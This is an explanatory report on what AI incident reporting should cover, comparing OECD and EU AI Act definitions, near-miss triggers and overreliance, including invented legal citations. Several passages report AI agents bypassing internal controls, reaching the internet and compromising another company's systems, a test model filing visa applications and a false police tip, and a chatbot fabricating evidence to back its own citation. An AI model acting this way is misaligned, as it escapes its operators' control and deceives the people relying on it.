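# What AI incident reporting should cover: malfunctions, oversight lapses, transparency failures and misplaced reliance

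## What an AI incident report is and which failures are disputed

AI incident reporting means notifying a regulator, the public or the operators of a database that an AI system has caused harm or nearly did. The report is usually a short document describing what happened, which system was involved, who was harmed and, as far as the reporter knows, why. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up a common template with 29 entries, narrowed down from 88 candidates. Seven are compulsory, and the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* lists among them a description of the event, the type and severity of the harm, and the connection between the AI system and the incident.

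The disputes begin with that connection. Sometimes an AI system malfunctions. But it may also work exactly as its makers said it would and still harm people, because nobody checked its output or because the people affected never learned that software had contributed to the decision. People disagree about whether anyone should have to report such events.

### Who reports, and what for

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted reports by what prompts the sender to report. Under mandatory reporting, regulation requires organisations to report certain events, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, the person or group concerned chooses whether to report, and may report to a professional body instead. Citizen reports come from members of the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. CSET assumes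 an independent outside recipient throughout, so an engineer's note to her own manager would not count.

The two obvious candidates for a mandatory reporting duty are the developer and the deployer. The developer is the company that builds an AI system or model (EU law says "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a police force. The developer may have the technical logs but not know what happened to a patient, while the hospital has the patient's file but little insight into the model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that no single actor can see every sign of harm. They cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

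People want different things from these reports: early warning, correction, accountability and learning. An authority that learns of a faulty system early enough can warn its other users. Correction means fixing the system and, ideally, remedying the harm. The OECD describes a health-care system that put White patients ahead of Black patients because it linked medical need to cost; developers and other experts cut the bias by more than 80%. Accountability means establishing who was responsible and making them answer for it, with a penalty if necessary. Learning takes longer but reaches more people. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a body of reports gives evaluators real behaviour to test for and insurers a better idea of which precautions reduce risk.

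Accountability and learning conflict as purposes of incident reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and concluded that systems serving both purposes are rare. A voluntary channel to a regulator fails if the people who know most expect to be fined for using it. They suggest building separate systems, such as a voluntary scheme for sharing information and a citizens' channel that can trigger an audit. Hoefer sees the same difficulty for companies, because a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff.

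A regulator's purpose affects which failures a reporting duty should cover. A report of a software fault exposes a flaw in a product, while a report that a supervisor had stopped reading the alerts exposes a person to blame. The more a duty covers human conduct, the more its reports will probably require people to admit fault. A regulator who mainly wants to learn from incidents can accept that and offer protection in return. One who mainly wants to impose penalties needs to define reportable failures more precisely, since it is hard to punish people for failing to report something that nobody can define.

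### Incident, near miss and hazard

In May 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The word "use" extends the definition to systems that worked properly, and "indirectly" extends it to harm that came about through a human decision.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD also defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not. Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends a dangerous dose. This is an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill, and a near miss if the pharmacist catches the error. A software update that makes such recommendations likely is a hazard even before a doctor asks for a dose. Near misses and hazards partly overlap, and few writers keep them entirely separate.

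Others define incidents differently, which makes their counts and proposals hard to compare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes both alleged harm and "near harm". Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, and they reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system itself, such as a flaw that nobody has yet encountered. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, extends the scope to "control incidents", which are significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls. These incidents may affect nobody outside the company.

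Sidhu and colleagues observe that the definition of an incident affects what organisations monitor, report and investigate, and that in regulation it also determines who has obligations and who is liable. A company that must report crashes will log them, but it has little reason to record how often its customers follow bad advice if it doesn't have to report that. An investigator three years later will find no records, and their absence can be mistaken for evidence that there was no problem.

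Public databases of AI incidents existed before any legal duty to report them. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor presented in 2021, or to the AIAAIC Repository, and both filter submissions before publishing them. Wei and Heim judge that such databases often lack the detail needed to learn from incidents. In August 2023 China ordered providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The OECD began monitoring news stories about AI harm the same year and published its definition in 2024. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a duty to report "serious incidents", in June 2024. California passed a reporting law for developers of the most capable models in 2025, and New York has since adopted the same legal category. Mostly specialists followed these developments until July 2026, when OpenAI said that its agents had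 bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised systems at the AI start-up Hugging Face. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that lawmakers have debated stronger controls ever since. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials judged the event to be below the state's reporting threshold. In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live government website. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that a White House task force promptly called disclosure mandatory for all AI companies, although its statement named no penalties.

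### Four kinds of failure

A malfunction is an AI system not working as intended, or falling short of the performance its documents state. Malfunctions are the natural core of a reporting duty and the easiest part to defend. Oddly, though, the developer writes those documents. If two companies sell the same 95% accurate system, one promising 99% accuracy and the other 90%, only the first company's system has malfunctioned.

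An oversight lapse is a failure of the people or procedures that should supervise, check or stop an AI system. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected this only in late September, and the police criticised the delay. That delay raises a question about the company's monitoring, separate from any about the model's conduct.

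A transparency failure occurs when users, affected people or authorities do not receive information about an AI system that they needed or were owed. For example, a lender fails in this way if it rejects an applicant without telling her that software scored her, when the law entitles her to know, even if the score was right.

A reliance failure happens when a person follows an AI output they should have rejected (overreliance) or ignores one they should have followed (underreliance). These failures can be hard to identify, because what the person should have done depends on what they could have known at the time.

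One event can involve several of these failures. The OECD describes an Atlanta man who spent ten days in jail because a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. Whether the wrong match was a malfunction depends on the error rate the maker had stated. Acting on the match without establishing whether he had been in Louisiana looks like overreliance. If the police had a rule requiring a second source before an arrest and nobody enforced it, there was also an oversight lapse. If nobody told the man that software had identified him, there was a transparency failure too.

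An incident can also involve none of the four kinds of failure. A swindler used deepfake videos of Brad Pitt to talk a woman out of 830,000 euros, and the software presumably worked as the swindler intended. The OECD's definition still covers the case, because somebody's use of AI led to harm. A reporting scheme can make the four kinds of failure conditions for filing a report, or list them as possible causes in reports filed for other reasons. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's template already has room for overreliance and human error as causes. People dispute whether such failures should be enough to require a report when the software has met its specification.

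One argument for including failures in which the software performed as promised is that the injured person is no better off for learning that it did. Sidhu and colleagues also relay an argument from earlier work on incident databases that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate, so a scheme that accepts only grave single events will miss them. The argument against is that every category a legislature adds means more forms for companies to write and more for an authority to read, often by hand. Officials also made careless decisions and sent out opaque letters long before they had AI. Appeals and courts exist to deal with those problems, and it isn't obvious that a clerk's mistake should be treated as an AI incident because the clerk was following a software suggestion.

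### A tool that worked as documented

In an invented case that illustrates the disagreement, a benefits office uses a tool that flags claims as likely fraud. According to its documentation, one flag in ten is wrong. In a year it flags 2,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Caseworkers overturn 10 of those wrong flags and confirm the rest, so 190 households lose payments. The office's letters to these households do not mention the tool.

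The tool did not malfunction that year, because 200 of its 2,000 flags were wrong, which matches its documented error rate of one in ten. The human review, however, caught only 10 of the 200 wrong flags, or 5%. If the caseworkers also confirmed all 1,800 correct flags, then 190 of the 1,990 claims they confirmed were innocent, and the review lowered the error rate only from 10% to about 9.5%.

At least some of the 190 are reliance failures, though perhaps not all, because a claim can look fraudulent on paper even to the most careful reader. The case for an oversight lapse is easier to make. The office's managers had the documents, so they could expect around 200 wrong flags in a year like this one. They could also see that their staff had overturned very few, so they could have noticed the gap without opening a single file. The letters did not mention the tool, which may count as a transparency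 failure. The omission also limits appeals, because a household that has never heard of the tool cannot argue that it was wrong.

Under the OECD's definition, this was an incident if losing a payment in this way counts as a breach of rights or harm to property, because the office's use of an AI system led to harm through 190 human decisions. The 10 claims that caseworkers rescued are near misses. A duty to report only malfunctions would produce no reports from that year. Caseworkers looking for fraud without the tool might have wronged more than 190 households, in which case the tool did some good, but nobody can tell without figures from before it was introduced. That possibility is a fair point about whether to keep the tool, but a weaker argument against reporting, since a report is one of the few things that would prompt anybody to look for those figures.

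It is harder to say whose incident it was. The developer disclosed the error rate and may never learn how the office treated the flags. The office can truthfully reply that it bought a tool with known limits and left the decisions to people, but this is also how it came to issue 190 wrong decisions. The households have the strongest interest in filing a report, but they don't know that a tool was involved. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm from one model to many people as an open problem, so the year's errors might count as one incident or 190. Official bodies have not settled who is responsible for what, either. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), in which "SI" is the US government's current term for AI, left the division of responsibilities among developers,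 deployers and users for future work.

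## What triggers a report: malfunction, harm or near miss

A trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable. It can concern the event's cause (the system malfunctioned), its effect (somebody came to harm) or both. A legislature can also require a report when harm was close, even if nobody was harmed. Anyone drafting a reporting duty has to settle the trigger first, because if it leaves out careless supervision or a misleading letter, a later clause about who files the report won't cover them.

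### The parts of a definition

The OECD's definition is the natural starting point, since the European Commission has tried to align the EU's reporting rules with it. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reproduce it in full. It covers a "circumstance" as well as an event or a series of events, and it lists the harms that count:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
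- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A drafter can adjust four parts of such a definition separately: the event, its link to AI, the harm, and how severe the harm must be. The OECD defines the event very broadly. "Circumstance" covers a standing condition, such as a biased scoring rule that can't be tied to a particular date, and "series of events" covers harm that builds up slowly. The event can be linked to an AI system through its development, use or malfunction. The harm must have happened, but it needn't be severe, so a sprained wrist would count.

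The OECD defines two related terms, each by changing one part of its definition of an AI incident. A *serious* AI incident requires more severe harm: a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, or a serious form of one of the other harms. The definition of an AI hazard keeps the original list of harms but replaces "leads to" with "could plausibly lead to". A hazard therefore has no severity threshold either, so a delivery robot that could plausibly sprain someone's wrist qualifies.

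The EU's version is in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, contains the wording now in force. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption to how critical infrastructure is managed or run, if it is both serious and irreversible
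- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, but it omits harm to communities and leaves the word "serious" out of the clause on rights. It also links the harm to an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning", where the OECD refers to its "development, use or malfunction". The Act doesn't define "incident", so readers have to decide for themselves what the word covers. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act as vaguer than the OECD about seriousness.

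Public databases define incidents more broadly. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms from the deployment of AI systems. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so its repository is open to software that few people would call AI and to disputes in which nobody has established harm. This breadth works for databases because nobody is fined for failing to submit a case and editors can reject trivial ones. A law that required reporting under either definition would lose both safeguards.

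| Definition | Link to AI | Harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Development, use or malfunction | Actual | Any |
| OECD, serious AI incident | Development, use or malfunction | Actual | Death or serious harm |
| OECD, AI hazard | Development, use or malfunction | Plausible | Any |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | "Incident or malfunctioning" | Actual | Death or serious harm, but no "serious" in the clause on rights |
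| AI Incident Database | Deployment | Actual, alleged or near | Any |
| AIAAIC Repository | AI, algorithms or automation | Incidents and controversies | No fixed threshold |

### What the word "use" adds

A trigger that requires a malfunction excludes some events that fit the OECD's definition, because developing or using a system can cause harm even when the system does not malfunction. Suppose a company pays workers to label violent images for an unreleased model, and some of them fall ill from this development work. Or suppose the harm comes from use, because a school buys a tool built to comment on practice essays and has it mark final exams. The tool performs exactly as documented, but students who should have passed fail.

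The malfunction test still has considerable advantages for a law that carries penalties. A developer can apply it using its own logs, without finding out what happened to any patient or student, and can usually fix the flaw it reports. An inspector can check the developer's answer against a document.

Used alone, though, the test is too wide and too narrow. It would require a report for a two-minute outage at night that nobody noticed, but not for the exam tool ruining a year's results. It also gives developers a reason to promise less in their documentation. Customers partly limit this, because a tool with a documented error rate of 20% is harder to sell than one with 5%, but only if they read the documentation and have an alternative.

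Including "use" also makes the definition very broad. Read literally, the word covers any fraud committed with an image generator and any bad AI summary that a manager forwards. Only the causal link and the harm requirement narrow it, and "indirectly" loosens the causal link. That leaves harm as the main limit, but the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident includes harm of any size. This breadth suits an organisation that monitors the news and doesn't issue fines, but it would be unmanageable as a legal duty. A legislature that wants to cover human conduct will probably need to combine the broad causal link with a high severity threshold, roughly as the OECD did for serious incidents.

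### The EU's threshold for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the product regulator in the country where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include AI safety components in certain regulated products and systems used for any of a list of sensitive purposes. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty.

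The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, nearly eight weeks late, and invited comments until 7 November. The European Office of Cyprus reposted a later Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which said the guidance would be issued during 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the draft remains the best evidence of how the Commission reads the law.

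In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission tries to supply the missing definition of the event that triggers a report. It judges malfunctions against the system's intended and documented performance. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance characteristics, but advises against distinguishing strictly between incidents and malfunctions. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

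All of these examples concern the system rather than the people using it. The first also conflicts with the definition. A tool with a documented error rate of one in ten regularly misclassifies people while performing as stated, which is a malfunction according to the example but not the definition.

There is a reasonable argument for reading "incident" more widely. The legislators wrote "incident or malfunctioning", so "incident" should cover something that "malfunctioning" doesn't. Human use is the obvious candidate, especially as the Commission quotes the OECD's definition in a footnote and wants to stay close to it. EU medical-device law, which does define "incident", includes user errors caused by a device's ergonomics, as well as inadequate information from the manufacturer. But the Commission knew of that wording and still tied the AI Act's "incident" to performance. The question remains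 open until the Commission or a court settles it.

#### Serious, irreversible, large scale

The Commission's threshold for harm to health is fairly low. Its list of qualifying harms, taken from medical-device guidance, includes life-threatening illness, a new or prolonged hospital stay, and temporary impairment of a bodily function. Medical or surgical intervention to prevent such an injury also counts. If an AI system's error leads to surgery that prevents permanent damage, the surgery itself is serious harm, so an event that looks like a near miss is reportable.

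The threshold is much higher for infrastructure, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include the loss of civil registries that nobody can reconstruct, a power substation that would take years to replace, and a satellite. If an AI system cut power to a million people and engineers restored it after three days, the outage would probably not qualify under this heading, though any resulting deaths would qualify under another.

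The clause on fundamental rights is the most contested. Although its text does not require a serious infringement, the Commission argues that it must be read narrowly because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. The Commission would limit reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", but it gives no number for "large scale". The Charter is the EU's catalogue of fundamental rights. Recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender would qualify, as would a credit-scoring system that shuts out people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission also wants a filter because authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action.

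That reason is partly sound, but the legislators put "serious" into the other three clauses and left it out of this one, which looks deliberate. A test of scale also misses grave wrongs to individuals. The jailing of the man over a handbag theft after a false facial recognition match would not, on its own, amount to a large-scale infringement. The Commission's closest example is a biometric system that *frequently* misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. That pattern would show only after somebody had collected several such cases, which is the purpose of incident reports.

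Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The Commission adds that the cost of the damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price, and that cultural value and people's livelihoods also matter. For environmental harm, it draws on EU laws on environmental liability and environmental crime, but its list of examples is unfinished and ends with an empty placeholder.

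#### Exceptions and deadlines

Article 73 creates a narrower duty than the four harms suggest, because the Act defers to older reporting laws. Under Article 73, developers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A death caused by scan-reading software would normally be reported to the medical-device regulator instead. The same limit applies to developers of systems on the list of sensitive uses if they already have equivalent reporting duties. In the draft, the Commission applies it to AI safety components in electricity, water, gas and road traffic, on the ground that two other EU laws already cover those sectors. The clause on critical infrastructure would therefore rarely apply to the systems that run it. Developers would still have to report a load-shedding system that cut off poor districts first,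 as discrimination.

Where the duty applies, the developer must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from the moment of awareness:

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
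| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms or is likely to harm people's collective interests in several member states. The Commission's draft also requires the infringement to be a serious incident, which means one of the four harms must have occurred, so near misses are excluded despite the phrase "likely to harm".

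The developer may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. This matters most for infrastructure, where two days will often be too short to learn whether the damage is irreversible. The Commission wants an initial report in such cases. The wording leaves some doubt about whose awareness starts the deadline. The period begins when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so on one reading, if a hospital waits a week before calling the developer, the developer has a week less to report.

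After reporting, the developer must investigate. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now exclusively supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines.

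### When the EU duty begins

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law came into force, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the AI Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk and its requirements for them. These rules and requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

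Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus does not postpone, and published guides give different start dates for its reporting duty. The *Article 73* page at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which also still list the Commission's guidance as a draft.

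The online edition's dates fit the wording better, because the legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the reporting duty. In practice, however, the central bank's dates are the ones that matter, because Article 73 binds only developers of high-risk systems and the provisions that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, including every system on sale today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It therefore seems that nobody can owe a report under Article 73 before December 2027.

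Under Article 111, if a bank starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and the developer never significantly changes its design, Article 73 will not apply to the system, even if it does serious harm in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception. Their developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

The Omnibus also narrowed the duty by moving machinery to a group of products, including cars and aircraft, that Article 73 does not cover. The legislators intend to write AI safety requirements into the machinery law instead. The Commission's 2025 draft had named machinery, lifts and toys as products whose AI systems would fall under the article, so its list is now out of date for industrial robots.

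### Whether to include near misses

The AI Act requires actual harm, and the OECD's hazard shows what a trigger looks like without it. Near misses lie between the two.

The main argument for including near misses is that they happen sooner and more often than injuries. Suppose a software update makes a hospital's dosing tool recommend a dangerous dose once a day, and pharmacists catch 99 in every 100. If only injuries trigger a report, the regulator will wait about 100 days, on average, for the first one, and will then have a single case to study. If near misses count too, the first report can arrive on the first day, and after 100 days the regulator will have about 100 cases to compare. The regulator also learns that the pharmacists are preventing nearly all the injuries, which is useful to know before a hospital reduces their number.

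Near-miss reports give less extra warning as more sites use a system. If 50 hospitals install the same update, an injury occurs every two days on average, and near-miss reports bring the warning forward by only a day or so. They are therefore most useful for systems with few users, or for harms so rare or serious that nobody should wait for the first one.

Other EU laws already require organisations to report some incidents based on the disruption they could cause. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires essential and important entities to report incidents capable of causing severe operational disruption. The directive on the resilience of critical entities covers incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. A water company may therefore have to report an event that nearly stopped its pumps, but Article 73 does not require the developer of an AI system that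 nearly stopped them to report it.

The first objection is that near misses have no natural limit. The number of people injured in a year is finite, and somebody can usually find them, but almost any wrong answer could hurt somebody who acted on it. A chatbot developer with 100 million users would have to imagine what each of them might have done with its answers. The Commission already worries about floods of pointless reports of incidents that did cause harm. Removing the harm requirement would greatly increase that risk, and the extra reports would take work to write and read.

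The term "plausibly" is also vague. The OECD attaches no probability to it, so two honest engineers can look at the same output and disagree about whether it could plausibly lead to harm. Fining one of them for not reporting it would punish a difference in judgment. Near misses are easier to identify in aviation because investigators can measure how close two aircraft came, but there is no comparable measure of how close a wrong answer came to causing an injury.

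A legislature can address much of this by defining near misses more narrowly than the OECD defines hazards. It could require a report only when an output would have killed or seriously injured an identifiable person if nobody had stepped in. The dangerous dose meets that test because a pharmacist stopped a prescription written for a particular patient, but a wrong answer that a chatbot user ignored does not. The rule would leave out cases in which only luck prevented the injury, such as when a patient took the dose and happened to tolerate it. The legislature could include those cases where the medical risk is well documented, but this would lead to more disputes about what counts as luck.

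Regulators could also ask for totals, such as the number of outputs that staff overrode each quarter. Totals are easy to collect and hard to misunderstand, but they show little about causes, and employees who know that a regulator counts their overrides may start to override less. A voluntary channel carries no penalties, so it doesn't need a precise definition of what is reportable. But careful organisations will use it most, which makes them look worse than careless ones.

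Near misses may also differ from the errors that cause harm. Pharmacists are likely to catch the glaring errors, such as a tenfold overdose, while those that reach patients may be small and believable. A regulator with 99 near misses and one injury could therefore end up fixing the wrong fault. That is a reason to analyse the two kinds of report separately, but the 99 are still worth keeping because they show that the update went wrong.

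On balance, the objections are strong enough to rule out a general duty to report anything that might have caused harm. They are much weaker against a narrow duty to report averted deaths and serious injuries. Hazards without an identifiable victim probably belong in a voluntary scheme.

### The benefits office under each trigger

The benefits office's fraud-detection tool performed as documented, but 190 households lost their payments because of its wrong flags, and caseworkers rescued another 10 claims. A malfunction trigger would cover none of this. The OECD's ordinary definition of an incident can cover the lost payments, but they are a serious incident only if the harm to property or breach of rights was serious. The arrangement was arguably a hazard before the first payment stopped, because anyone who had read the documentation could expect about one flag in ten to be wrong. A general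 near-miss trigger would add the 10 rescued claims, but one confined to averted deaths and serious injuries would not. The AI Incident Database could take both groups if somebody submitted them. Under the AI Act the tool is probably high-risk, since it affects access to an essential public service. It is unclear whether there was an "incident or malfunctioning". The tool performed as documented, so it falls outside the Commission's definition of a malfunction, but its wrong flags are misclassifications, which the Commission gives as its first example. Even if those count, 190 households might not be "large scale", although a report would be more likely if the wrong flags fell mainly on one ethnic group. If the tool is already in use and its design doesn't change significantly, its developer and the office have until August 2030 to comply.

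## When people rely on outputs they should have checked

In the benefits office, caseworkers confirmed 190 of the 200 wrong flags from a tool that performed as documented. Whether a reporting duty should cover this case depends partly on what the caseworkers did wrong.

### What counts as overreliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition of overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one shouldn't. The paper treats overreliance as a behaviour, not a feeling or attitude. A programmer overrelies when she accepts generated code with a security hole, even though she has the expertise to reject it.

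Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't determine what people do. A caseworker with 60 files to clear by Friday may distrust the tool and still confirm its flags, while a colleague who thinks highly of it reads every file. This distinction helps anyone designing a reporting duty, because nobody can audit how a caseworker felt about the software, but a log can show which flags she confirmed and how long she took.

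If the definition is taken literally, all 190 confirmations count as overreliance, even where any careful reader of the file would have made the same mistake. That is probably too broad for a legal duty. It is fairer to count only the outputs that the caseworkers should have rejected, but someone has to reopen each file to identify them.

Deception by an AI system complicates this. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot whether a case it has cited is real, and the chatbot invents a court record as proof. The lawyer tried to check, though not very well, and the chatbot's false evidence made the check fail. It may be impossible to tell from outside whether the chatbot invented the record to convince her or simply made a second error. Either way, an investigator who records only "overreliance" leaves out the more useful finding that the chatbot produced false evidence when asked to verify its own citation.

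Underreliance is the opposite failure, as when a nurse silences a correct alarm and the patient deteriorates. Ibrahim and colleagues write that people underrely on machines because they overestimate their own abilities, remember the machine's past errors or can't see how it reached its answer. A duty to report only overreliance would create a bad incentive, because a hospital could bring its reports down to zero by telling staff to ignore the software.

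Ibrahim and colleagues also describe overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgment, which can erode the skill needed to check the system's outputs. A doctor may slowly lose the ability to read scans unaided even if no patient is harmed. Audits and surveys are better suited than incident reports to detecting this loss of skill.

### How to measure it

An experimenter can measure reliance by giving people advice from an AI system, making some of the advice wrong on purpose, and counting what they accept. The share of wrong advice that people accept is the overreliance rate, and the share of correct advice that they reject is the underreliance rate. The benefits office, assuming again that its caseworkers confirmed every correct flag, would have these results:

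| | Confirmed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong flags | 190 | 10 |
| 1,800 correct flags | 1,800 | 0 |

That is an overreliance rate of 95% and an underreliance rate of 0%. Accepting every flag would give rates of 100% and 0%, so the caseworkers did only slightly better than no review. Both rates are necessary because a caseworker who overturned every flag would have an overreliance rate of 0% but let every fraud through.

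A good experiment also needs a group that works without the tool. Suppose caseworkers who never saw the flags would have judged 60 of the same 200 innocent claims fraudulent. The flags then account for about 130 of the 190 wrong decisions, and the other 60 are mistakes caseworkers would have made without them.

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong, so an organisation usually learns its overreliance rate late, if at all. Ibrahim and colleagues add that overreliance becomes harder to define when people ask a chatbot for advice about their careers or relationships, because there may be no correct answer to compare the advice with.

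The research they review gives a fairly good picture of what encourages overreliance. Language models produce invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones, tend to agree with the user, and can imitate expertise through citations and assertive phrasing. Showing how certain the system is can change how much people rely on it, and so can an interface that makes them pause before accepting an answer. People who are short of time or dislike effortful thinking are more likely to accept what they see. An employer can give people more time, but the developer controls the model and usually most of the interface, so developers can learn from reports of overreliance even when a user made the final mistake.

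### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the best-documented examples of overreliance, because anyone with access to court records can check whether a cited case exists. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such incidents in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem. Charlotin's count was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

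The figure is worldwide, but the cases are unevenly spread across countries. An earlier breakdown in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) listed 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada and 74 from Australia. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so the 70% share probably overstates America's part in the problem. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list. He announced its hundredth confirmed or suspected case in October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

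Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions that Charlotin describes as judgment calls. A judge has therefore looked at nearly every entry, which makes the list more reliable than most incident databases. But the list is incomplete, because it misses fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

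Some entries leave little doubt about what happened. A lawyer in Indiana admitted that he had drafted several briefs with generative AI without verifying the citations. Charlotin records that three of the briefs each cited an invented case, and that the recommended penalty was $5,000 for each and the final penalty was $6,000. In Arizona, a judge found that 12 of the 19 cases cited in a brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Cronkite News (2025) reports that three of the citations were to cases that did not exist but included case numbers and the initials of real judges on that court.

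Citing invented cases usually does modest harm. The other side pays its lawyers to look for cases that don't exist, the court loses time, and a litigant may lose an argument that a real precedent would have supported. A New York judge has also warned that invented opinions could damage the reputation of the judges named as their authors.

No mandatory AI incident scheme seems to cover any of this. A general chatbot that helps a litigant write a brief is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the harm would rarely be serious enough to require a report. The Californian and New York duties cover only critical safety incidents. Wasted legal fees might meet the OECD's ordinary definition of an incident, and the AI Incident Database could accept the cases, but nobody is obliged to submit them. Ibrahim and colleagues, who searched that database for overreliance, cite a brief with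 six invented cases as an example.

The courts deal with the person who filed the brief. They have no general duty to notify the developer, and they often could not tell from the record which developer to notify. Social Science Space reports that most of the incidents up to mid-December 2025 did not identify a particular model. Those that did named a wide range of products, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, specialist legal tools and the writing assistant Grammarly. A developer therefore could not determine from all 2,334 decisions how many of the errors came from its own product.

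### Professional negligence or a design problem

One can object that none of these cases is an AI incident. A lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has broken a duty much older than generative AI, and the courts can punish him. Calling this an AI incident moves attention away from the lawyer, who could have prevented it in a few minutes. By the same logic, a regulator would have to collect reports of accountants who don't check their spreadsheets.

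This seems right for the Indiana lawyer, but it doesn't fit most of the entries because, as Hicks notes, most involve people representing themselves. The legal software vendor Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026, out of roughly 1,500. A tenant who fights an eviction without a lawyer has no professional training, and she may have asked a chatbot because she couldn't afford someone who knew how to check its answer.

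When many people make the same mistake with the same kind of product, the product is probably part of the cause. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observed that the problem had persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Invented citations come with party names, case numbers and judges' initials, the details that make a citation look genuine.

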